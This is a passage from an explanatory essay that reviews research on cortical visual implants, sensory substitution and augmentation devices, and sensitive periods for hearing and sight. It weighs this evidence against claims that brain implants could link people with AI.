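Researchers have been evoking phosphenes, or spots of light, through electrodes on the visual cortex since the 1960s. One early system used six electrodes to produce phosphenes in the patterns of braille letters, which its user read with 73 to 85% accuracy, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*. The spots served as a code, so they didn't need to form a picture. William Dobelle led that work, and *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* mentions later reports of system failures, infections and seizures with his implants.

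Phosphenes produced at the same time usually don't combine into a shape, although researchers had hoped they would work like the bulbs on a scoreboard. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision* (Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues, 2020), one participant saw two large blobs when researchers stimulated five electrodes together.

Beauchamp's team instead traced each shape on the cortex by stimulating electrodes one after another. Similarly, if someone presses several points into your palm in the pattern of a Z, you feel a vague patch, but if they trace the Z with one finger, you recognise it at once. The team could also place a phosphene between two electrodes by splitting the current between them, which made the line smoother. They tested sighted people who already had electrodes in place for epilepsy treatment, and two blind people with implants on the surface of the cortex.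 Without training, one blind participant correctly named 14 of 15 patterns from a set of five, and the other named 37 of 40 from a set of four, identifying one as "N as in Nancy".

This advance came from the stimulation software. The map in each person's visual cortex had survived years of blindness, and once the software sent the pulses in a sensible order, people recognised the letters straight away.

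The paper's summary gives a top speed of 86 forms a minute, from a test in which the only forms were a line going up and a line going down. The participant got 26 of 30 right, which is about 0.6 bits a second if both forms were equally likely. A test with three shapes at 30 a minute gives about 0.5 bits a second. Both tests had fixed pauses for answering, so the participant might have gone faster, but the usable rates in these tests are far below Musk's figure of 10 bits a second for typing on a phone.

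Tracing shows only one phosphene at a time, which makes moving objects hard to convey, and electrodes on the surface of the cortex need currents large enough to raise the risk of seizures. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (2021), Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues used 96 fine needles that enter the cortex and need about a tenth of the current. They implanted the needles in a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years, and removed them after six months, as planned, without complications.

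*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that stimulation produced phosphenes at 88 of the 96 electrodes, and that several could appear at once without merging. The woman with the implant could make out the edges of objects and some letters. *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* reports that she could make out five of the 26 letters: I, L, C, V and O. Everything she saw through the implant fell within less than four degrees of her visual field, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length.

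### Why more electrodes may not sharpen the picture

An engineer would naturally try using more and smaller electrodes. Fine and Boynton's simulation of V1 gives reasons to doubt Musk's claim about Blindsight, Neuralink's planned visual implant. He wrote in March 2024 that it would start out like early Nintendo graphics but "ultimately may exceed normal human vision", New Atlas reports.

The simulation calculates how far the current from each electrode spreads and which neurons it reaches, then adds up those neurons' receptive fields to predict what the person would see. Its predictions of phosphene size and brightness correlated with what patients in earlier studies had reported, with correlations between about 0.77 and 0.88.

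It predicts that smaller electrodes will barely shrink the phosphene once the patch of stimulated cortex is less than about half a millimetre in radius, because the phosphene's size depends on the receptive fields of the neurons in the patch. The phosphene may even become harder to interpret, since a very small patch contains neurons tuned to similar angles and can produce a streak or a cross instead of a dot.

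Packing electrodes closely together has the same problem. V1 devotes far more of its surface to the centre of the view than to the edges, and engineers had hoped to take advantage of this by crowding electrodes into the part that represents the centre. In the simulation, neighbouring electrodes there produced overlapping phosphenes. Fine and Boynton compared three layouts, and the one with the fewest electrodes gave the clearest picture. A demonstration from the University of Washington (2024), where they work, shows a cat drawn with 45,000 pixels next to the simulated view through 45,000 electrodes, which is blurry.

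An implant could avoid this problem by stimulating each neuron according to its own receptive field. That would require knowing what each neuron responds to, which researchers normally learn by showing pictures to a working eye. Fine and Boynton write in Discover's *Brain Implants Like Neuralink's Blindsight Help Restore Sight, But Face Pixel Problems* that nobody has suggested a sensible way to learn this in a blind patient.

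The evidence from patients is mixed on whether neighbouring electrodes produce distinct phosphenes. According to the ophthalmology review, electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart gave Fernández's participant separate phosphenes. But Fine and Boynton cite informal observations from another implant, in which neighbouring electrodes produced irregular shapes that people could not tell apart. Researchers also disagree about why phosphenes fail to form letters when they appear together. Fernández's team suspects that surface electrodes excite too much tissue, which better hardware could fix. In Fine and Boynton's simulation, letters are unreadable even without interference between electrodes. They therefore suspect that the brain doesn't group the separate spots into one shape, a problem that better hardware would not obviously fix.

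The simulation covers only V1 and does not model learning. A person who used such an implant for years might learn to interpret patterns that look like a blur at first. Nobody has tested this with thousands of electrodes.

These results suggest that the merger argument's third premise, that a wider channel raises the usable rate, depends on where the channel connects. People with retinal implants already see as sharply as the pixels allow, so smaller pixels should help, and Science Corporation is designing a chip with better resolution. In the cortex, extra electrodes may add capacity that no one can use. A device for exchanging ideas would face the same problem as cortical implants, probably in a worse form, because neuroscientists understand V1 far better than the areas involved in abstract thought.

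### Blindsight and the current trials

The ICVP, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, probably has more electrodes than any other cortical implant now in people. Its first two recipients have 400 and 512 electrodes, according to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*, and surgeons at Rush University Medical Center announced a third implantation on 29 October 2026. The team compares the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander. It won't let anyone read, recognise a face or put away their cane (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*).

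Blindsight would send camera images to the visual cortex in a similar way. In June 2025 Musk said the first implants would come within six to 12 months, but Neuralink had reported none by 11 October 2026, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. In early November Musk called the device "ready from an engineering standpoint" and said it was waiting for regulators (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*). On 3 December he said the first implantation was coming soon. US regulators gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation in September 2024, but this only speeds up their review and does not mean the device has passed it (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

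A recent case shows how easily people could misread results from these implants. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who had been blind for more than three years when he received an array like the one in Fernández's study. Two days after surgery, during the first stimulation tests, he said he could see people moving near him. He later read large letters and words with the implant switched off. Some of his natural sight had returned, and much of it remained 18 months after surgeons removed the array. Nobody knows why it returned, though a faint pupil response before the operation suggests that some of his optic nerve had survived. If the team had tested him only with the implant on, they might have attributed all of his sight to the implant.

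## Replacing one sense with another, and adding new ones

Sensory substitution uses one sense to deliver information that normally comes through another, for example by turning camera images into touch or sound. It needs no surgery, because the signal enters through healthy skin or ears. Sensory augmentation uses similar equipment to supply information that no human sense picks up, such as the direction of magnetic north.

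Replacing one sense with another and adding a new sense both resemble a human-AI merger more closely than cochlear and retinal implants do, because the brain has to extract a new kind of information from a pathway that already serves another purpose. Adults can learn to do this, sometimes within hours, but so far they have taken in information this way only slowly and in small amounts.

### Feeling a picture on the back

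In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a dental chair with 400 vibrating pins in its back, in a 20-by-20 grid. They introduced it in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). Each pin vibrated when its part of a television camera's picture was bright, so a person in the chair felt a coarse version of the picture on a 25-centimetre square of skin.

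*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes how 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people learned to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, participants were still near chance after 60 attempts. When the researchers corrected their mistakes, participants reached 60% accuracy after 54 attempts and took about six seconds to answer. When participants could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right by the third block of 18 attempts, in a second or less.

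Seven people blind from birth practised for more than 40 hours each and learned to recognise about 25 objects, including a coffee cup and a telephone. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify, but by the fifth encounter they often needed less than ten seconds. They could also describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another.

Controlling the camera affected both how well people performed and what they felt. They described sensations on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues suggested that people locate a sensation in the outside world when it changes in step with their own movements. Panning the camera shifted the pattern on the skin predictably, much as turning your eyes shifts the image on your retina. A few people ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged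 the image.

Experienced users could judge the direction of stripes with the camera still, so movement was not essential for everything. But if the hypothesis is right, a link that only delivered an AI's conclusions might feel like the fixed camera. People might need to probe the AI and feel the signal change in response to experience its conclusions as being about the world.

White and colleagues blamed the chair's limits on its coarse grid rather than on the skin. But they also found that switching off half the pins made surprisingly little difference to how well people detected small details, which makes this explanation doubtful. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*, a 2019 review, reports that the skin of the back could not handle the chair's resolution and that outdoor scenes easily overloaded its users.

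### Hearing a picture

The ear can distinguish far more than the skin of the back. The vOICe (the capitals stand for "oh, I see"), invented by Peter Meijer, turns each camera picture into about a second of sound. The software scans the picture from left to right, while the sound moves from the left ear to the right. Height becomes pitch and brightness becomes loudness. A horizontal line sounds like a steady tone, a vertical line like a brief burst of many pitches, and a line rising to the right like a tone that slides upwards.

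Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, measured how much visual detail trained users could make out by ear. Eight of the nine participants had been blind from birth and the ninth from early in life. They had trained for 73 hours on average, in weekly two-hour sessions. They listened to pictures of a letter E converted to sound and judged which of four ways its arms pointed. Each person's acuity was based on the smallest letter size at which they were right more than 60% of the time.

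Their acuity ranged from 20/200 to 20/600, and five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. The table compares them with users of other devices.

| Device | Points in the picture | Acuity |
|---|---|---|
| Argus II retinal implant | 60 | 20/1,260 at best |
| Early tongue stimulator | 144 | 20/860 |
| PRIMA retinal implant, without zoom | 378 | 20/417 on average |
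| The vOICe | 25,344 | 20/360 for the middle participant |

The vOICe produced this result with a 66-degree field of view and equipment costing about $200. This doesn't show that its users saw better than people with PRIMA. They listened repeatedly to still pictures of single letters and took about nine seconds to answer. Picking one of four directions conveys at most two bits, so their usable rate was about 0.2 bits a second. They had no time limit and might have gone faster if asked.

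Most of the picture was also lost. Striem-Amit and colleagues estimate that an acuity of 20/360 corresponds to about 4,500 of the 25,344 pixels, so The vOICe's users heard less than a fifth of the detail sent to them. People with PRIMA, by contrast, saw about as sharply as their pixels allowed. More training might have helped The vOICe's users. *How well do you see what you hear?*, a later study of untrained sighted people, notes that the original result doesn't separate the device's resolution from the skill of its users, whose brains had adapted to blindness.

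Tongue stimulators use a small grid of electrodes instead of vibrating pins. The tongue needs only weak currents, and newer versions have 324 points. They follow movement better than The vOICe, which must finish sweeping one image before starting the next. But users can't eat or talk normally while wearing one. Lee, Nau and colleagues (2014) found in *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently* that success with the BrainPort, a commercial tongue device, did not depend on intact visual pathways, so tongue stimulators may suit people who cannot have a retinal implant.

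### How arbitrary the code can be

The vOICe's code matches a common association between high pitch and high position, which might make it easier to learn. In *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomly assigning 60 sighted adults to one of three codes. The first was the usual code. The second swapped the axes, so pitch gave horizontal position and time gave vertical position. The third gave each picture its own arbitrary tone, so there was no rule to learn.

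After less than 30 minutes of training, both groups with a rule identified far more pictures than the group without one, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. This suggests that a consistent structure matters more than whether the code feels natural. However, the group using the usual code still scored nine percentage points higher, and 20 people per group may be too few to detect a modest advantage. An earlier study that Kucinkas and colleagues cite found that swapping the axes did make the sounds harder for beginners to interpret.

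Across all three groups, people also recognised only 30% of new pictures, compared with 60% of the ones they had practised. Guessing would give 20%. The group without a rule lowered the figure for new pictures, because it had nothing to apply to them. Still, half an hour seems enough to start learning such a code but not to become fluent in it.

*Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, published in August 2026, also examined early learning in blindfolded sighted adults, and it warns against treating its results as evidence about everyday use. Trials with blind people remain scarce. *Audio-motor and related audio-spatial interventions for spatial function*, an October 2026 review of sound-based training for people with impaired vision, found ten studies with 151 participants in total. Only two explicitly reported assigning participants at random.

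### What the visual cortex contributes

When blind people read Braille or use a substitution device, brain scans often show activity in their visual cortex. *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex* reports that in users of tongue devices, some areas respond to shape and others to movement, much as in ordinary vision.

Activity in a brain area does not prove that the area is helping with a task. Researchers can test this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil held against the head to send magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the cortex beneath it. If people then do worse, the area was probably contributing. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, pulses to the visual cortex make people who went blind early worse at reading Braille and locating sounds, but do not affect sighted people's performance on the same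 tasks. That review also describes a blind expert Braille reader who lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. Kucinkas and colleagues cite a similar experiment with The vOICe, in which the pulses disrupted people's ability to interpret the sounds.

The brains of people blind from an early age develop differently, so these results may not apply to sighted adults. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* (2008) provides better evidence about them. Sighted volunteers practised telling Braille characters apart, and some of them wore a blindfold for five days. On the fifth day, pulses to the visual cortex made the blindfolded group worse at the task but did not affect the others. A day after the blindfolds came off, the pulses no longer had any effect.

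Five days is probably too short for the brain to grow new long-range connections, so some route from touch to the visual cortex presumably already exists in sighted people. The volunteers also kept their Braille skill after the visual cortex was no longer involved, which suggests that other areas had stored much of what they learned.

The visual cortex can also respond to touch without being needed to interpret it. *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex* (Silson, Gouws and colleagues, 2022) describes a person with low vision who reads enlarged print by eye and Braille by touch. Part of this person's visual cortex responded to Braille, but tests with magnetic pulses showed that it was not involved in telling the characters apart.

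### Seeing, hearing or working it out

Bach-y-Rita believed that users of his devices really saw. He argued in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that "we see with our brain, not our eyes", since even in normal vision only nerve signals travel beyond the retina. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (Ortiz, Poch and colleagues, 2011) linked activity in the visual cortex during training to blind people's reports of seeing.

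The philosophers Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray have argued that using such a device is more like reading. A reader sees marks on a page and has learned what they stand for, but doesn't see the things described. Similarly, someone might hear a rising tone and know that it means a sloping line. Most laboratory tests can't rule this out, because they use only a few patterns, which people could memorise.

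*Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?* (Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a partial test of whether people perceive through a new signal. Perception is automatic, in that people cannot decide to stop hearing where a sound comes from, so users who have to interpret a signal deliberately are not yet perceiving through it. An automatic response is not necessarily perception, though, because fluent reading is automatic too. By this standard, the reports of people ducking in Bach-y-Rita's chair are some of the best evidence for perception, although they are only a few anecdotes.

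The dispute matters for supervising an AI mainly because deliberate interpretation takes effort. If a person has to decode every signal from an AI, they have less attention left for the thinking the link is supposed to support.

### A belt that points north

Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005), in *Beyond sensory substitution*, tested whether people could acquire a sense that humans lack. Adults wore a belt containing a compass and a ring of small motors, and the motor nearest north vibrated. After six weeks of training, the belt improved their performance in orientation tests, and half of them said the quality of their experience had changed.

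A current model of the belt has 16 motors, according to *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations*, and only one vibrates at a time, so each reading carries at most four bits.

In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore the belt for seven weeks. One said that "space is getting wider and deeper". Wearers' ratings of how their sense of space had changed rose week by week, while those of five people who trained without a belt did not. But the belt did not significantly improve people's ability to walk back to the start after following a winding path. The groups were small, and the paths may have been short enough for people to manage with their ordinary sense of balance and movement.

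*Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test. After six weeks of everyday training, 27 people wore the belt while exploring a virtual city, and 26 others explored it without one. The belt group's median error in pointing north was about 80 degrees smaller than the other group's, even with the belt switched off. But the researchers had deliberately kept the other group from knowing where north was, so this difference shows only that the wearers had learned where north was from the belt.

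The other differences are smaller but more informative. Wearers pointed to unseen buildings about ten degrees more accurately and found their way to a destination about 44 seconds faster. Even these gains may not all come from the belt, because wearers had actively practised for more than two hours a day during a six-week training period that the other group didn't have. That practice might have improved their navigation without the belt.

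Kärcher and colleagues gave a belt to a person who had gone blind later in life, hoping its signal would eventually guide them without distracting them from traffic and other hazards. Some of König's wearers said they used the belt without noticing it. Witzel's team tested a device that signals north through sound. People easily learned to operate it, but the team found no such automatic use after five days, which may be too short a time.

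### Rats that detect infrared light

A belt can send only what the skin can feel. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, bypassed the skin by connecting an infrared sensor directly to the brains of six adult rats, which cannot otherwise see infrared light. Electrodes stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, pulsing faster as the light at the sensor grew stronger, up to 400 times a second.

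The rats had already learned to get water by poking their noses into whichever of three ports lit up. When the researchers switched the lights to infrared, the rats at first poked at random and sometimes scratched their faces, as if something had touched them. They took 26 days on average to meet the researchers' standard, and then chose correctly 93% of the time. They swept their heads from side to side to find the source, much as people in Bach-y-Rita's chair had swept the camera.

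The rats could not see the infrared light. When it came on but the electrodes stayed off, they chose correctly only 8% of the time and usually didn't choose at all. They were also using the light's strength, because they did worse when the pulses indicated only that infrared was present and not how strong it was.

Choosing among three ports with 93% accuracy conveys about 1.1 bits. The rats took about 1.3 seconds per choice, so the usable rate was a little under one bit a second. That time includes moving to the port, so the rate is not an upper limit on what the electrodes could deliver.

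Hartmann, Thomson and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding a Panoramic Representation of Infrared Light*, gave rats four sensors facing in different directions, and the rats learned to use them in less than four days. They learned faster when the sensors' positions matched the cortex's map of the whiskers, but they could learn without a match. According to Neuronline's *Augmenting the Senses*, when the researchers swapped the left and right sensors in trained rats, the animals immediately turned the wrong way but adjusted within a day or two.

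Adding a new sense did not seem to damage an old one. In the first experiment, 83% of the neurons recorded in the stimulated area still responded to the whiskers after months of use. *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (Thomson, Zea and colleagues, 2017) confirmed in behavioural tests that rats with the implant could still judge the width of a gap with their whiskers, and some became better at it. Other rats received the infrared signal in their visual cortex and learned to pick the one port that had both a visible and an infrared light.

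These are the most encouraging results here for merger, because adult brains learned to use a signal about something their bodies cannot detect and combined it with a natural sense. But the signal conveyed only the strength and direction of a light, which is much simpler than an idea. The researchers also could not tell whether the rats perceived infrared as something out in the world or felt a strange touch on the face and had learned what it meant.

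### Why few blind people use these devices

After more than 50 years of research, the white cane remains the most widely used mobility aid. It costs little and gives immediate information about the ground ahead. *iReach*, a 2025 paper by developers of a simpler aid, attributes the low uptake of substitution devices to their tendency to overload users with sound or touch. The developers have an interest in saying so, but outdoor tests of Bach-y-Rita's system also found overload.

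In *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired*, Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested two devices that send warnings rather than whole pictures. The BuzzClip vibrates near obstacles. NOA, which is worn on the shoulders, uses cameras and AI to identify obstacles, then plays a sound from the obstacle's direction. Thirteen blind or partially sighted people walked an indoor obstacle course with a cane alone, with a cane and the BuzzClip, and with a cane and NOA.

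| | Cane alone | With BuzzClip | With NOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed, as a share of preferred speed | 68% | 57% | 60% |
| Body collisions per person | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Both devices slowed people down, and only NOA reduced collisions. Twelve of the 13 participants preferred it to the BuzzClip, though eight complained about its size or weight. People had little time to get used to either device, so the slowing might fade with practice. One of the researchers works for NOA's maker. The BuzzClip is no longer sold, which is another reason people may hesitate to spend months learning to use a device.

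NOA's approach is relevant to merger because its AI discards nearly all of the camera picture and passes on the few facts a walker needs. In an earlier example of this approach, the psychologist Frank Geldard designed a code in the 1950s that was suited to the skin and conveyed language through five vibrators on the chest, each with three strengths and three durations. White and colleagues report that after a few hours of training people could receive messages about twice as fast as skilled Morse operators. By contrast, people took minutes to recognise an unfamiliar object when 400 vibrators copied a picture.

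A supporter of merger could argue that electrodes in the cortex would avoid the limits of skin and ears. The infrared rats show that this can work, but they had at most four sensors, and Neuronline's account leaves open how much artificial information a brain area can absorb. Electrodes also would not remove the limits of attention, because a person would still have to notice the AI's signals and decide what to do while hearing, seeing and thinking about everything else.

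## Why age at first input matters

People deaf from birth have no memory of speech to match a cochlear implant's signal against, so the age at which they first hear matters far more than it does for adults who lost their hearing late. Toddlers who receive an implant usually learn to talk. Adults deaf from birth who receive one rarely learn to follow speech by ear alone, although it may let them hear a doorbell and make lipreading easier.

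Neuroscientists attribute much of this difference to sensitive periods, and anyone old enough to supervise an AI is past the ones described here. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has suggested getting around this by waiting to have children until brain implants work, so that the children can grow up with them.

### The timing of a brain response

A sound produces a small electrical wave, called P1, at the scalp. The signal passes through a chain of relays on its way to the auditory cortex, and each relay adds a delay. The total delay shrinks as the pathway matures. Sharma, Glick and Durkee (2014) report in *Cortical plasticity and reorganization in hearing loss* that P1 appears about 300 milliseconds after the sound in newborns, 125 in three-year-olds and 60 in adults.

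In *A Sensitive Period for the Development of the Central Auditory System*, Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002) used this delay to judge how mature the auditory pathway was in people with implants. They first measured 136 people with normal hearing and fitted a curve that gives the expected delay in milliseconds as 155.6 − 32.7 × ln(age in years). They then played the syllable "ba" to 107 implant users who had been deaf from birth or since their first year. Each had used an implant for at least six months, and the average was about three years.

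| Age at implantation | People tested | P1 delay normal for their age |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.5 years | 57 | 55 (96%) |
| 3.6 to 6.5 years | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| Over 7 years | 21 | 1 (5%) |

In 13 of the late-implanted group, aged 15 on average, P1 arrived about 100 milliseconds late. On the fitted curve, P1 arrives at that time in a baby less than a year old. Three people who had used their implants for eight years or more still had delayed responses, so practice did not seem to fix the delay.

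The boundaries at 3.5 and seven years are approximate. Sharma's team grouped the participants after collecting the data, and several children implanted between five and seven had normal timing. But the pattern held when the sample grew to 235 children, and *Speech-Evoked Cortical Auditory Potentials as Biomarkers of Auditory Maturation in Children*, published in February 2026, gives the same two ages.

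### Deaf cats

Researchers can't ethically delay a deaf child's implant as an experiment, but they have delayed implants in cats deaf from birth. *Plastic changes in the auditory cortex of congenitally deaf cats*, by Klinke, Hartmann and colleagues, reports that cats implanted early learned to use sound to guide their behaviour. In *Hearing after congenital deafness* (2002), led by the neuroscientist Andrej Kral, cats implanted at five to six months ended up with a much smaller area of responsive auditory cortex than cats implanted younger with a similar amount of listening experience. According to *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* (Lyness, Woll and colleagues, 2013), five months of stimulation brings activity in the auditory cortex to about the level of a hearing cat's if the cat is implanted before three months, but no amount of stimulation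 does so if it is implanted after six months.

Kral and his colleagues suspect that the connections between auditory areas are part of the problem. Sound first reaches the cortex in the primary auditory area, which normally exchanges signals with higher areas that help interpret the sound. In cats implanted late, the layers of cortex that handle this exchange respond weakly, which would leave the brain receiving sound but unable to use what it knows to interpret it. Scans of people fit this idea. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* (Campbell, MacSweeney and Woll, 2014) describes a study in which speech heard through an implant activated both primary and higher areas in adults who had gone deaf after learning to talk. In five adults who had gone deaf before learning to talk, it activated only the primary area.

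The higher areas may be less impaired than this suggests. *Against cortical reorganisation* cites recordings from one of them in adult deaf cats, where neurons responded to an implant much as they do in hearing cats. Some of the damage is also partly reversible. The cortex's map of high and low notes deteriorates in cats deafened soon after birth, but Carlyon and Goehring report that stimulation begun in adulthood partly restored it in some animals.

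### Learning to talk

A normal P1 does not guarantee normal speech. *Spoken language development in children following cochlear implantation* (Niparko, Tobey and colleagues, 2010) followed 188 children at six US centres who had received implants before the age of five, along with 97 hearing children, for three years after implantation. The implanted children gained 10.4 points a year on a standard test of understanding speech and 8.4 on a test of speaking, compared with the 5.4 and 5.8 predicted from their scores before surgery. After three years, their average scores were still below normal for their age.

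Scores rose about one point a year faster for each year younger a child was at surgery. So within the first five years, the effect of age was more gradual than abrupt, and it was modest compared with the effect of having the implant. Children also progressed faster if they had some hearing before surgery, if their parents interacted with them well, or if their families were better off.

Surgeons now give children cochlear implants much earlier. The recommended minimum age fell from four years in 1990 to 12 months, according to Sharma, Glick and Durkee. Even at these ages, a difference of a few months seems to matter. İkiz Bozsoy, Parlak Kocabay and Yücel, in *Vocabulary and Functional Communication in Preschool‐Aged Children With Cochlear Implants*, reported in August 2026 that children implanted at 12 to 18 months had larger vocabularies and communicated better at ages two to six than children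 implanted at 19 to 24 months. Children implanted earlier have also been hearing for longer at any given age, which could account for some of the difference.

Many children with implants remain behind hearing children for years. In a Swedish study from October 2026, *Temporal Auditory Resolution, Timed Motor Responses to Auditory Cues, and Phonological Processing*, the children with implants were at least eight years old and had received their first implant nearly eight years earlier on average. Most of them repeated the consonants in made-up words less accurately than hearing five- and six-year-olds had in earlier research. Lyness and colleagues describe American teenagers who received implants between the ages of two and five. Only 38% of them wrote about as well as hearing students.

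Hearing and language may also have different sensitive periods. *Effects of Early Auditory Experience on Word Learning and Speech Perception* (2010) found that children who received cochlear implants earlier did not perceive speech better than those who received them later. It suggests that the sensitive period for learning to connect a word's sound to its meaning ends earlier than the one for perceiving speech.

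### Late sound or late language

Children who receive cochlear implants late may have lacked language as well as sound. Over 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. A child who waits until six for an implant may therefore have spent six years without full access to any language. Lyness et al. and Campbell et al. both argue that researchers have confused language deprivation with auditory deprivation.

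Their best evidence comes from deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them. These children reach language milestones at the same ages as hearing children. In one retrospective comparison, they also perceived and produced speech better after receiving cochlear implants than deaf children with hearing parents did. The groups were small, but the result counts against the idea that signing makes the auditory cortex less able to process sound later.

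Other differences between early and late groups are just as hard to separate. *Resting-state EEG reveals global network deficiency in prelingually deaf children* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found less efficient brain networks in 24 children implanted after age 3.5 than in 31 implanted before. The late group was also two years older on average. The researchers adjusted for age and nonverbal intelligence, but they could not adjust for everything that affects how early a child gets an implant. The cat experiments avoid this problem and make a sensitive period for hearing very likely, but they can't show how much of a late-implanted person's difficulty comes from hearing and how much from language.

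There is even less evidence on adults deaf from birth. Sharma's study included three, who received implants at ages 18, 31 and 34. Lyness and colleagues describe a study of 13 implant users. Six of the seven who understood speech well had gone deaf after learning to talk, compared with two of the six who understood it poorly.

Adolescents who already hear with one ear show that some flexibility remains. *Cortical imbalance following delayed restoration of bilateral hearing in deaf adolescents* (Anderson, Cushing and colleagues, 2022) studied 13 young people who had received an implant in the right ear before age five and one in the left about ten years later. The left auditory cortex responded unusually strongly to the new ear, although the researchers had expected the cortex to favour the familiar ear and change little. Its responses shrank over the following months, but after as much as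 14 months they had not settled into the balance found in people who grow up hearing with both ears.

### Children who gain sight late

Cataracts can blind a baby by clouding the lens of each eye. Surgeons in wealthy countries remove them within months, but many children in India have waited years. Project Prakash, a programme led by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, treats these children and studies how they learn to see.

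Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested five of these patients, aged eight to 17, in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, the patients felt a toy block and then had to pick it out by sight from a pair. They were right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When they both studied and chose the block using the same sense, they were right 92% of the time by sight and 98% by touch, so they could tell the blocks apart by sight but had not yet connected what they saw with what they felt. Some improved greatly when retested, in one case after only five days.

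Other abilities need even less experience. *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset* (Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues, 2015) reports that nine newly sighted children immediately saw two illusions in which lines of equal length look unequal. *Development of pattern vision following early and extended blindness* (Kalia, Lesmes and colleagues, 2014) measured how faint a pattern 11 patients could detect. Five improved substantially after surgery, and the gains did not depend on their age when they gained sight.

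Patients treated this late usually see far less fine detail than normal, even with glasses. Some losses occur even with much earlier treatment. *Early visual experience and face processing* (Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues, 2001) found that people who had lost only their first two to six months of vision still struggled, at least nine years later, to tell apart faces that differed in the spacing of their features. Babies that young can't yet do this task, so the missing months must have disrupted something the ability later builds on.

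These studies involve very few people, and doctors often can't establish how much a child saw before surgery. Eyes that had cataracts for years may also have other defects, such as involuntary movements that blur the image, so not every lasting problem is in the brain. There is no equivalent evidence from electronic implants. Gama and Lehmann noted in *Compensatory plasticity* (2015) that only adults could receive retinal implants, and PRIMA's recipients were mostly elderly.

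### What closes a sensitive period

In a young animal, exposure alone can reshape the cortex. If a rat pup hears one tone continuously at the right age, its auditory cortex devotes too much space to that tone. An adult's cortex usually changes only when something marks the input as important. *Dynamic Brains and the Changing Rules of Neuroplasticity* (Voss, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes several cellular "brakes" behind this shift. Inhibitory neurons mature and restrain their neighbours. Perineuronal nets, which are meshes of proteins and sugars, form around some cells and hold their connections in place. Myelin, the insulation on nerve fibres, carries proteins that limit new growth.

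The periods when the brain adapts most easily end at different ages for different abilities. In rats, the period for tuning neurons to single frequencies lasts from about day 11 to day 14 of life, and the one for sounds that change in frequency from about day 25 to day 33. In the human auditory cortex, the early surplus of synapses, the connections between neurons, ends at about 3.5 to four years, and myelin looks adult by seven or eight. Sharma, Glick and Durkee note that these ages match the two limits in the implant data. The match is suggestive, but many other things also change in children at those ages.

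Researchers can release the brakes in adult animals by weakening inhibition, breaking up the nets or disrupting myelin. Most of this isn't safe in people, so they have tried existing drugs instead. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013) tested the ability to name a musical note without a reference, which people rarely acquire unless they start music lessons very young. Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off, and similar drugs had restored plasticity in mice.

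Gervain's team gave valproate or a placebo to 24 young men with little musical training and had them practise linking six notes to people's names. In the first round, the valproate group identified about five notes out of 18 and the placebo group about 3.5, when guessing would give three. The groups then swapped treatments, and the advantage did not appear again. The team thought the names learned in the first round might have interfered with the second. Even if the first-round advantage was real, it was a gain of one or two notes by about a dozen men, none of whom acquired absolute pitch in the ordinary sense.

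The antidepressant fluoxetine shows that results in animals can carry over poorly to humans. It helped adult rats with amblyopia, or lazy eye, recover vision in the weak eye. Huttunen, Palva and colleagues (2018) then gave fluoxetine or a placebo, along with visual training, to 42 adults with amblyopia. Both groups improved, but the fluoxetine group improved no more than the placebo group.

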